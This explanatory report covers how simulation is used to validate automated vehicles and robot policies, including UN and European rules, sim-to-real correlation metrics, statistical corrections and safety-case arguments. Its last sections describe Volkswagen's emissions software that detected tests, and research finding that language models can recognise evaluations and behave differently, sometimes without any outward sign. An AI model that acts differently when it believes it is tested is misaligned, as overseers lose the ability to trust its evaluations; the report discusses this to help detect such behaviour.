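The authority would also see the real vehicle respond to cut-ins on a track. These tests must vary the closing speed and the gap, use a car, a motorcycle and a bicycle where suitable targets exist, and include some unavoidable collisions. They could reveal the longer delay if the authority chose a case near the limit.

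The assessor has to understand simulation to do all this. The regulation names the standards that assessors must know on functional safety and on hazards that arise without a fault, and it requires some knowledge of cybersecurity, but it names no standard on validating simulators.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving under separate treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without type approval, such as the United States.

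Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and it enters into force after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The global regulation affects manufacturers only through national law. Each country is expected to start incorporating some or all of it into its law, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

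Both sets of rules rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle regulations do. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that wrote them, told WP.29 that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria. The remark is in the session reports collected in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The safety case must consist of claims, arguments and evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

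The manufacturer must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that all three methods are credible. Part 4 of the European regulation requires a demonstration of credibility only for simulation. The wider requirement is an improvement, because a track test with a dummy on a rail also needs an argument that its result applies to a real pedestrian.

A proposal submitted just before the June vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have required manufacturers under the draft global regulation to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. This would be useful because a manufacturer may use one toolchain for braking and another for sensors, and a general statement about "the simulator" could hide a gap between them. The proposal also dealt with confirmatory track testing, in which an assessor checks for itself some of what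 the manufacturer has reported. It clarified that a group of detailed paragraphs applies when this testing "is conducted or required", which suggests that the testing is not always compulsory, unlike the minimum physical tests in the European regulation.

A guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret these general requirements consistently, without creating new obligations. A version dated 13 November 2026 went to WP.29 that month, and a vote could follow in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could therefore take effect some weeks before WP.29 adopts the guidance.

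A second phase of work has begun. In October the European Commission listed testing and credibility questions that the first versions had not addressed, and Japan proposed studying end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision-making (both papers are summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Japan's concerns include how hard it is to reproduce such a system's behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. These systems are also harder to validate in simulation. If a conventional system behaves differently in the simulator and on the road, engineers can compare what it detected in each, but an end-to-end model may not produce this intermediate result.

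Regulators are also considering virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other UN vehicle rules. Participants at a May 2026 workshop mostly favoured building on the automated-driving rules, but had yet to agree on definitions, uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and auditors' skills, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). At a later workshop, Britain and the European Commission presented a proposal based on Regulation No. 185, and the manufacturers' association OICA presented a different, "multi-layer" approach. GlobalAutoRegs still listed credibility levels, safety margins and the qualifications of authorities among the open issues. Part 4 leaves these three matters largely to the manufacturer and the assessor.

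Industry standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. ISO/PAS 34506, a specification ISO issued in 2026, qualifies virtual test environments by their performance, development process and use. These criteria largely overlap with Part 4. Separating them is helpful because a well-made simulator can still give a misleading result if someone uses it for the wrong test.

### When credible models make an unreliable toolchain

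A toolchain links many models, often from different suppliers, and small errors that are acceptable in each model can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole toolchain. Barbedienne and colleagues, who include engineers from Renault and Stellantis, compared the European regulation with four other credibility frameworks. They concluded that all five were designed for single models and that none gives a systematic method for judging a combination of models.

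In the cut-in test, for example, suppose the simulated camera, computer and brakes each respond 0.03 seconds sooner than the real ones, and the manufacturer accepts errors of up to 0.05 seconds in each. All three models pass, but together they make the simulated taxi brake 0.09 seconds sooner than the real one. The simulated taxi avoids a collision by less than 0.09 seconds, so the real taxi crashes.

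Sensitivity analysis, which Part 4 requires, helps only partly. The method that needs the fewest runs changes one parameter at a time by a small amount. It takes only 51 runs for a toolchain with 50 parameters, but the results apply only near the starting conditions. For example, a small change in tyre grip may make no difference on dry asphalt, where the brakes are the limiting factor, but may determine the outcome on a wet road. A more rigorous method, which computes Sobol indices, varies all the parameters over their whole range and can detect such interactions. With 1,000 samples, it would take about 52,000 runs for the same toolchain, and it would still measure the influence of individual parameters rather than of a whole model, such as the camera model.

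Barbedienne and colleagues considered adapting a technique from AI research in which engineers remove parts of a neural network to see which ones matter. Removing the camera model from a toolchain would leave the next model with no input, so they suggest replacing the camera model with a simplified or degraded version and measuring how much the final result changes. This is not yet an established method.

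They also describe the European regulation as "general and qualitative", and criticise credibility frameworks for relying on what manufacturers and suppliers report about themselves. This is only partly fair to Part 4, which requires manufacturers to carry uncertainties through the whole toolchain, as is needed for the three small timing errors, and lets the authority run physical tests of the complete toolchain. But these whole-toolchain checks are optional or unspecified. Part 4 lists validation of separate models, the vehicle, the sensors and the integrated system, but requires only "one or more" of them. Making validation of the integrated system compulsory for any result that decides a safety claim would answer most of the objection.

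### Uncertainty that remains after approval

Eriksson (2026) argues that approval leaves the remaining uncertainty to be managed on public roads. The European regulation partly accepts this. It treats the remaining risk as acceptable for the vehicle to enter service once the authority is satisfied, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

The manufacturer must report serious collisions without delay and certain other problems within a month. It must also submit a yearly report showing that the vehicle's performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to rerun real incidents in the approved toolchain and report whether the results match, although this could test the simulations directly.

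The case for this arrangement is that no amount of testing before release could remove the uncertainty, as the figure of 30 million hours shows. The small-series limit also restricts how many people a mistake can affect. But monitoring only protects people if somebody notices a problem before it causes serious harm, and collision reports arrive too late for those involved. Eriksson's objection is therefore strongest where a manufacturer relied on simulation for a rare and deadly scenario, because years may pass before road data show whether the simulator was right. The motoring federation FIA supports the new UN rules, but its advocacy director called them a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology" in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

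### China and the United States

China has based its national regulation on the draft global regulation. Its representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese version contains additional and more detailed provisions.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly acts after the vehicles are on the road. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases and "advanced testing methodologies", and is taking comments until July 2027. When it also asked for views on the draft global regulation, Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, supported requiring safety cases but warned that without independent assessment they could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. Consumer Reports also asked for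 miles driven to be reported along with crashes, because the number of crashes alone is not enough to judge a system's safety. The European regulation already requires yearly figures per hour or kilometre.

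## Robot policies scored in simulators and video models

European approval rules leave it to manufacturers to show that their simulators are accurate enough. Researchers who work with robot arms can measure a simulator's accuracy more directly, because an arm does little harm when it drops an object. They can let the arm fail hundreds of times in a laboratory, run the same task in the simulator and compare the scores.

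The system under test is a policy, a program that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the can", into movements of a robot arm. Most policies in these studies are neural networks trained on recordings of people operating robots. The usual score is the percentage of trials in which the arm completes the task. Some teams also give partial credit, such as half marks if the arm grasps the object but does not deliver it.

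### Matching a simulator to real scenes

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated versions of two common laboratory set-ups. They wanted whichever of two policies performed better on a real robot to score better in SIMPLER too, so that laboratories could use the simulator to guide development. They did not expect it to reproduce real success rates.

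The team replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a can that the real arm had picked up with the same commands.

To match the scene's appearance, the team put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm. When they made only the drawers and arm realistic and left out the photograph, the simulator ranked policies no better than before, and its success rates were further from the real ones.

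Physical properties mattered less. The team used rough estimates of mass and friction, and varying the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams barely changed the correlation with real results. But the tasks mostly involved rigid objects, so this finding may not apply to tasks such as folding a shirt.

### Correlation and ranking

Li and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in two ways. The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 if the real and simulated scores lie on a rising straight line. The scores need not be equal, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1. The team's own measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), considers only mistakes in ranking:

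MMRV = average over policies i of the largest |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

Here R is a policy's real success rate, and j runs over the policies that the simulator ranks wrongly relative to i. If there are none, policy i contributes zero. Ranking two policies in the wrong order adds little to the metric when their real success rates are almost equal.

The team tested each of six policies in 75 real trials of picking up a can. Three of the policies were RT-1 at different stages of training.

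| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Difference (points) | Largest misranked gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | −21.0 | 6.7 |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | −12.0 | 5.4 |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | +0.4 | 6.7 |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | −19.3 | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | −12.3 | 0 |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | −10.6 | 0 |

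The MMRV is (6.7 + 5.4 + 6.7) / 6 = 3.1 points, or 0.031, and the correlation is 0.976. Yet the simulator ranks the best three policies in reverse order. The correlation is high largely because two of the policies are so poor, and without them it falls to 0.62. The reversal may be due to chance, which could easily produce a gap of 6.7 points between two policies with 75 trials each.

The simulator predicts the success rate itself much less reliably. Its estimate is almost exactly right for one policy and 21 points too low for another. In a different task, putting an aubergine in a basket, Octo-Base succeeded 43% of the time in simulation but only 23% in reality. No single adjustment would correct all these errors.

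SIMPLER was still far better than the common shortcut of measuring how closely a policy's outputs match the actions in recorded demonstrations. Over three groups of tasks, SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.31 for the shortcut. The shortcut is an open-loop test, so it cannot show how small errors build up once the arm starts to move.

The simulator also predicted a weakness that the team had not yet seen in reality. In simulation, Octo-Base's success rate varied from 0% to 29% depending on the colour of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. When the team then covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

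### Video models in place of physics

Building simulated scenes takes time, and cloth and liquids are hard to simulate. Some teams instead use a video model that generates the next camera images from the current ones and the policy's chosen movements, as the Waymo World Model does. The policy responds to the generated images, and the cycle repeats.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video model to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

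The team then edited the starting images to add new backgrounds, distracting toys or unfamiliar objects, and recreated these scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble. It also revealed dangerous behaviour, such as closing a laptop with scissors on the keyboard, and the real robot did the same with props. However, each episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

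Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran 30-second episodes in a video model and compared the results with RoboArena, a benchmark that gathers real tests from a network of evaluators. A language model that can interpret video acted as the judge, scoring each episode from 0 to 5. It gave credit for progress made before the video broke down, so a policy did not fail just because an object vanished from its gripper, but a lenient judge might excuse a real mistake. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such scores contain the errors of both the video model and the judge.

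Other 2026 studies vary widely in size and agreement. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also used RoboArena policies. *Physical Canvas* (2026) combined vision with touch, and *DreamFAR* (2026) included folding a T-shirt.

| Study | Policies and tasks | Trials | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 policies, 5 tasks | More than 1,600 real trials in all | r = 0.86 and MMRV = 0.06 for one policy across changed scenes |
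| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies, RoboArena tasks | 4,186 generated episodes | r = 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, RoboArena tasks | 90 matched sessions per policy | r = 0.983, MMRV = 0.002 |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 60 scenes per policy and task | Average r within a task = 0.885 |
| *DreamFAR* | 2 policies, 3 tasks | 32 real and 32 generated per policy and task | r = 0.71 |

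These correlations are not directly comparable. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the video model received the first image of each session and the policy's sequence of actions. If those actions came from the real trial, the policy never had to respond to a generated image, and the model's task was easier than fully replacing the trial. DreamFAR's correlation was calculated from six points, so the true value could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97.

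*ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. Its model also returns the arm's position to the policy. The model is trained to preserve the results of failed actions, because one trained mostly on successes may predict that a clumsy grasp will succeed.

Predicted success rates can be too low or too high. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found, from 20 trials per task, that video models tended to underestimate real success, as Veo did. DreamFAR overestimated it, and so did the models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026). That paper tested three policies on three tasks, with only five real trials for each policy and task, too few to measure the size of the error well.

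### How much a good correlation is worth

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the most real success a team could lose by relying on a simulator with a given correlation to real results. This is a worst case, so typical losses will be smaller. With 15 or more policies, a simulator with a correlation of 0.9 can still give its top score to a policy that always fails, even when another always succeeds. The paper also examines 51 correlations from eleven robot papers. None guaranteed that picking the top-scoring policy for each task would come within five points of the best choice. Even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

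A correlation between simulated and real results pooled over several tasks can be high merely because the same tasks are hard in both. The simulator may still fail to distinguish better policies from worse ones within each task.

The MMRV gives a tighter limit. If no policies tie for first in the simulator on any task, the average loss from choosing the top scorer is at most the MMRV times half the number of policies. For the can task, this is 3 × 3.1, or about 9.4 points. The actual loss was 6.7 points, the gap between the fully trained RT-1 and the best policy.

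An average of per-task MMRVs can still mislead a team that wants one policy for every task. Suppose policy A succeeds in 90% of real trials on task 1 and 30% on task 2, while policy B succeeds in 80% and 60%. B has the better average, 70% to 60%. A simulator that gives A 90% and 40%, and B 30% and 50%, ranks them correctly on each task, so its average MMRV is zero. But its average success rates are 65% for A and 40% for B, so the team would deploy A, the worse policy.

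Agreement also depends on which policies a team has tested. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the generated video. That risk may be acceptable when a team is choosing which version to develop next. But a warehouse may need the success rate itself, because even a correct ranking doesn't show whether its robot will drop one parcel in ten or one in five.

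### Correcting simulated scores with paired tests

A small number of real trials can correct the success rate from a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, call their version SureSim. It adapts a statistical method known as prediction-powered inference, whose basic formula is

corrected estimate = mean of the simulated runs + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired tests

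Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 2,000 simulated runs. The team also runs 100 separate paired tests. The results below use the same layout as those for the California pedestrian tests.

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Simulated failure | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The mean difference is (82 − 90) / 100, or −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 90 − 8 = 82%. This equals the real success rate in the paired tests only because the simulator's score was 90% in both sets of runs. If the 2,000 runs had averaged 88%, the estimate would have been 80%, because the paired cases would have been slightly easier than usual.

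The benefit is in the precision. The difference is −1 in nine pairs, +1 in one and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.08² = 0.0936. The variance of the 2,000 simulated results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The standard error of the corrected estimate is therefore

√(0.0936/100 + 0.09/2,000) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

The 100 real trials alone would give a standard error of √(0.82 × 0.18/100), or 3.8 points. Reducing that to 3.1 by real testing would take about 150 trials, so the simulation adds about as much precision as 50 more real trials. Without the correction, the simulated runs would give a 95% interval of about 89 to 91%, which is narrow but misses the best estimate of the real rate by 7 points.

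Even unlimited simulation runs would be worth only about 58 extra trials, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the difference between simulation and reality. Reducing that uncertainty takes more paired tests or a simulator that agrees with reality more often.

The correction also applies only to the policy that the team tested, so a new version needs new paired tests. In the can task, correcting one version of RT-1 by the error measured for another would have given badly wrong results.

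### Savings on robots and cars

Badithela and colleagues tried the method with a policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate. They tested the policy on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired tests and 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% confidence interval was 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 from the real tests alone. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for an equally narrow interval. With π₀, a general-purpose policy, it needed a little over 20% fewer.

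A tiny difference in the object's position can decide whether a single run succeeds or fails. To make the pairs agree more often, the team averaged 20 simulated runs from positions within a two-centimetre square around each real starting point.

The method gave no benefit when π₀ started from three easy positions and scored 98% in reality. The simulated scores had almost no correlation with the real ones, and the differences between the two varied about twice as much as the real scores, so including the simulation would only have added noise.

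Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, reduce this problem by multiplying the simulated scores by a weight, which shrinks towards zero as the correlation does. With the best weight, the share of the variance that remains is

1 − r² × k / (k + n)

where n is the number of paired tests and k the number of extra simulated ones. In the worked example r is 0.62, the best weight is about 0.76, and the simulation becomes worth about 59 extra trials instead of 50.

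The team, mostly from the chip company NVIDIA, applied this to recorded drives by a self-driving car. With 138 paired episodes at junctions and 781 more in simulation, it estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle with 83% less variance than the real episodes alone would give. Matching that precision without simulation would have taken 807 real episodes. The correlation between simulated and real distances was 0.995, perhaps partly because the simulator rebuilt each scene from a recording of the drive. Simulation was almost no help for a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real speed errors was only 0.07.

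### When the paired tests do not represent real use

The correction assumes that the paired cases are a random draw from the conditions the robot will work in, and that the extra simulated cases come from the same conditions. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which uses the same method, first samples all its test environments and then randomly picks some of them for real trials.

Suppose instead that the team in the worked example ran all its paired tests in a bright laboratory, although a quarter of the robot's work will be in dim kitchens. The 2,000 simulated runs include dim kitchens in the right proportion. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 8 points in bright rooms and 40 points in dim ones, so its average error is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 40 = 16 points. The true success rate is 74%, but the team still reports 82% with a standard error of 3.1 points. More paired tests in the laboratory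 would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still be about 8 points too high.

Badithela and colleagues' data show how much the choice of test objects can matter. Their extra simulated objects came mostly from online collections, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models existed. In the main π₀ experiment, the average simulated score was 82.0% for the paired objects and 77.2% for the extra ones. The real average was 82.5%, so the basic formula gives 82.5 − 82.0 + 77.2 = 77.7%. Which of the two estimates is better, the real average or the formula's result, depends on which set of objects is more like those the robot will handle.

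Teams often test difficult cases on purpose, which also breaks the assumption. Luo and colleagues suggest correcting for this with importance sampling, as was done at Mcity. This works only if the team knows how common each kind of condition is in real use and has tested every kind at least occasionally.

Luo and colleagues also caution that their method estimates average performance, not the risk of rare, severe failures. If all 100 paired tests had succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, the formula would give a correction of zero with a standard error of zero. Yet in up to 3% of cases, the policy could still succeed in simulation and fail on the real robot.

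## The argument from test results to a deployment claim, step by step

Robot researchers use paired tests to calculate a corrected success rate, but that rate is only one part of the case for letting a machine work among people. To illustrate the other parts, suppose a developer wants to run an eight-seat driverless shuttle between a hospital's car park and its entrance. The shuttle would follow a 2-kilometre loop at up to 15 km/h, in daylight, with no snow or ice. The developer has tested it mostly in simulation but has also run 300 paired tests on a track.

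### The shuttle's safety case

The main claim is that the shuttle stops without touching a pedestrian who steps into its path at least 7 metres ahead, failing in no more than one such encounter in 1,000. The developer expects about 100 of these encounters a year, so the limit allows about one contact every ten years. With a delay of half a second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 5 metres to stop from full speed. Encounters in which someone steps out closer than 7 metres need separate claims, for example that the shuttle slows down beside parked cars.

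The evidence is a log of 30,000 simulated encounters and the 300 paired tests, in which the shuttle touched nobody. The argument needs the substitution step and several others to get from these results to the main claim.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, leaves developers much of the choice of what to claim. It defines "safe" as having an acceptable risk "as defined by the safety case" (quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). The developer therefore has to argue that one failure in 1,000 is acceptable and show that the shuttle meets this limit.

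Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that supporting claims should guarantee the main claim, not merely make it more likely. If all the supporting claims could be true while the main claim was false, the argument is incomplete. They also want developers to search for defeaters, which are reasons for doubting a claim, and record how they dealt with each one. The main claim about the shuttle needs at least seven supporting claims.

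| Supporting claim | Adequate evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The tested system is the deployed one | Matching records of the software version, computer, sensors and settings | Engineers changed a braking threshold to suit the simulator |
| The simulator is accurate where accuracy affects the verdict | Paired tests near the 7-metre limit, comparing detection time, braking and final gap | In a close case, the simulated shuttle stops and the real one does not |
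| Use stays within the validated range | The light, rain, speed and road surface in each simulated run, compared with those in the paired tests | Many simulated runs are in rain, but every paired test was dry |
| The scenarios and their weights represent the ODD | Several months of pedestrian counts on the loop, some held back as a check | Wheelchair users are common at the hospital but rare in the catalogue |
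| The pass criterion means safe | Staged contacts on the track that the scoring program reports correctly | The program ignores contact with a walking frame |
| The developer has counted the remaining uncertainty | A limit on the real failure rate that includes simulator error | The limit covers only the simulated runs |
| Changes reopen the evidence | A rule stating which tests to repeat after each kind of change | An update went out after a check of its average score alone |

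### Matching the simulated shuttle to the real one

Small adjustments made to get a simulator working can make the tested system different from the deployed one. The golf-cart tests described earlier were part of the TIGARS project. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, report that the project's simulated lidar ran too slowly, so the team used only the data from within 15 degrees of straight ahead. This made no difference to the team's test cases, but the same restriction could invalidate the shuttle's tests, because pedestrians step out from the side.

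The laboratory tests of the golf cart revealed problems that the simulator had not. The vision software often mistook a car printed on a white panel for a bed, and a single mistaken brake command forced the cart to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The blank space on the panel probably caused the misidentification, but the forced stop was an undocumented feature of the real cart. The shuttle's developer would also have to work out which problems come from the test equipment and which from the vehicle.

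Hungar's most basic requirement, in *Requirements on Simulation for Virtual Assurance of Highly Automated Vehicles*, is that each simulated run is valid, ideally differing only marginally from its real counterpart. How detailed the simulation must be depends on the question. A simple model may be enough to check whether the shuttle's software decides to stop, but checking whether the shuttle stops within 7 metres requires accurate models of braking and delays. Hungar also wants developers to state a simulator's limits clearly and use other methods outside those limits. For the shuttle, that could mean suspending the service when it rains.

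Some paired tests are much more informative than others. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure of its weight is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Here e is the evidence and c is the claim that the simulator gives the right verdict near the 7-metre limit. Suppose the pedestrian is 15 metres away and 20 paired tests agree. The chance of this might be 99% with an accurate simulator and 95% with an inaccurate one, giving a weight of only 0.02. For 20 agreements at 7 metres, the chances might be 90% and 20%, giving a weight of 0.64.

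These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally recommend ratings such as "low" and "high" instead. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners using Assurance 2.0 must decide for themselves how much weight is enough.

### What counts as a pass

A test oracle is the program that decides whether each run passed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an oracle that engineers validated on a previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, that validation does not show whether the oracle checks runs correctly against the new ones. Similarly, an oracle that worked well for ordinary pedestrians may miss a collision with a walking frame.

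"The shuttle passed 30,000 tests" is also too loose a claim, because almost any system will eventually pass that many if nobody counts its failures. Bloomfield and Rushby would require 30,000 successive encounters without a failure, and no other failures. The log must therefore include any runs that engineers abandoned or repeated.

Even a correct oracle can apply an incomplete criterion. A shuttle that made an emergency stop for every shadow would pass a test that checked only for collisions with pedestrians, but the stops might throw passengers from their seats. UL 4600 addresses part of this problem. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the standard requires a claim of acceptable perception to include both how often the system misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there.

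### Counting the remaining uncertainty

When the real shuttle fails, the simulator either fails too or wrongly passes it. Therefore

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulated pass and real failure)

If the 30,000 simulated encounters are a random sample from the loop's operational profile, the first term is below 3/30,000, or 0.01%, with 95% confidence. If the 300 paired tests are also a random sample and none was a false pass, the second term is below 3/300, or 1%. The two bounds add up to 1.01%, about ten times the limit in the main claim. A million more simulated encounters would still leave the sum at about 1%, because they would not lower the second bound.

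About 3,400 paired tests without a false pass would bring the total below 0.1%. At the pace of the California pedestrian tests, about 25 runs in half a day, they would take 68 days. But 3,400 physical tests without a failure would support the main claim without any simulation. To get more from the simulator, the developer needs an argument that relies on more than the number of times simulated and physical results agree.

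One possibility is to argue from a safety margin. Suppose the simulated and real stopping points never differed by more than 0.4 metres in the paired tests, and the simulated shuttle always stopped at least 1.5 metres from the pedestrian. The real shuttle would hit the pedestrian only if the error were almost four times the largest one observed. Engineers may be able to explain why a braking error that large is physically implausible at 15 km/h. This argument does not work for detection, because a shuttle that fails to detect the pedestrian may not brake at all.

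The developer could add a second braking system that uses a different sensor and different software. Bloomfield and colleagues cite experiments in which pairing separately written programs reduced the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. The improvement was smaller than independent failures would have produced, because different programmers made similar mistakes on difficult cases. Even a factor of 10 would bring the shuttle close to its limit, but the developer would have to test whether both systems miss the same pedestrians.

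Under Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule, doubt about the main claim is no greater than the sum of the doubts about its supporting claims. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the seven supporting claims, doubt about the main claim could be as high as 35%. To keep it to 5%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each.

### When the software or conditions change

A software update can improve average performance and still cause new failures. In a TIGARS experiment, retraining a neural network that detected attacks in computer traffic raised its accuracy from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that the original had classified correctly. If the shuttle's new detector recognises more pedestrians overall but fewer wheelchair users, its average score will not show the loss. The developer should repeat the earlier tests and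 examine every case that used to pass and now fails.

Some old evidence can still be useful after operating conditions change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. An assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter.

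After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would, and each further winter scenario adds less. The calculation assumes that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones, so it offers little help to a developer extending the shuttle's service from summer into winter. It also assumes that the software stays the same.

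### Volkswagen's defeat device

The argument for the shuttle needs an eighth supporting claim, that the shuttle does not act differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars showed why this needs separate evidence. The cars that passed emissions tests ran the same software as those on the road, and the laboratory could measure their exhaust accurately, but the software changed how the engine ran during a test.

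Regulators test emissions on rollers while the car follows a published sequence of speeds. The main American cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, according to Contag, Li and colleagues in *How They Did It*. The fixed cycle makes results comparable but also lets software recognise the test. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the steering-wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notice quoted in Autocar's *VW emissions scandal*.

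During a test, the software ran what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", which met the emissions limits. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration", which weakened the controls and raised nitrogen oxide emissions to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. Strict emission control has drawbacks for a manufacturer. Contag and colleagues cite a legal complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that Volkswagen's soot filters would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when the standard required 120,000.

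Road tests revealed the discrepancy. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the team drove set routes in California, and two of the cars were also tested on rollers at a state laboratory. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who worked on the study, give the project's award as about $69,387.

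On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). In September 2015 the EPA accused the company of cheating, and a week later it announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. The case covered about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three charges and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

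Contag and colleagues then examined the engine software. They found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions, and identified a different one, based on a timer, in the Fiat 500X. They also found strong evidence that Bosch, which made the engine computers, had created both kinds of device and that the carmakers had enabled them. Inspecting software this way can reveal a rule that no ordinary emissions test would trigger, but it requires access to the code and some idea of what to look for.

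Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add on-road tests to the approval process for cars (ICCT, 2014), and these tests later became part of type approval. A road test is harder for software to recognise than a fixed laboratory cycle because traffic and routes vary, but software could in principle still detect the measuring equipment or a typical test route.

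The shuttle might recognise a simulator by its unnaturally exact position data, or a test track by its lack of passengers. To check for this, the developer could compare the shuttle's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar situations during ordinary service. If it consistently left pedestrians 2 metres of space in tests but only 1 metre in service, the difference would defeat the eighth claim unless the developer could find another cause.

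### AI models that recognise tests

Engineers had to program the software in Volkswagen's cars to recognise a test, but language models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Some can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

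Heidari and colleagues used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, and did better than chance for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had recognised a test. The two sets of prompts differed in style and subject, so the internal signal may partly reflect those differences. Even so, the absence of any sign in a model's answers is poor evidence that it has not recognised a test.

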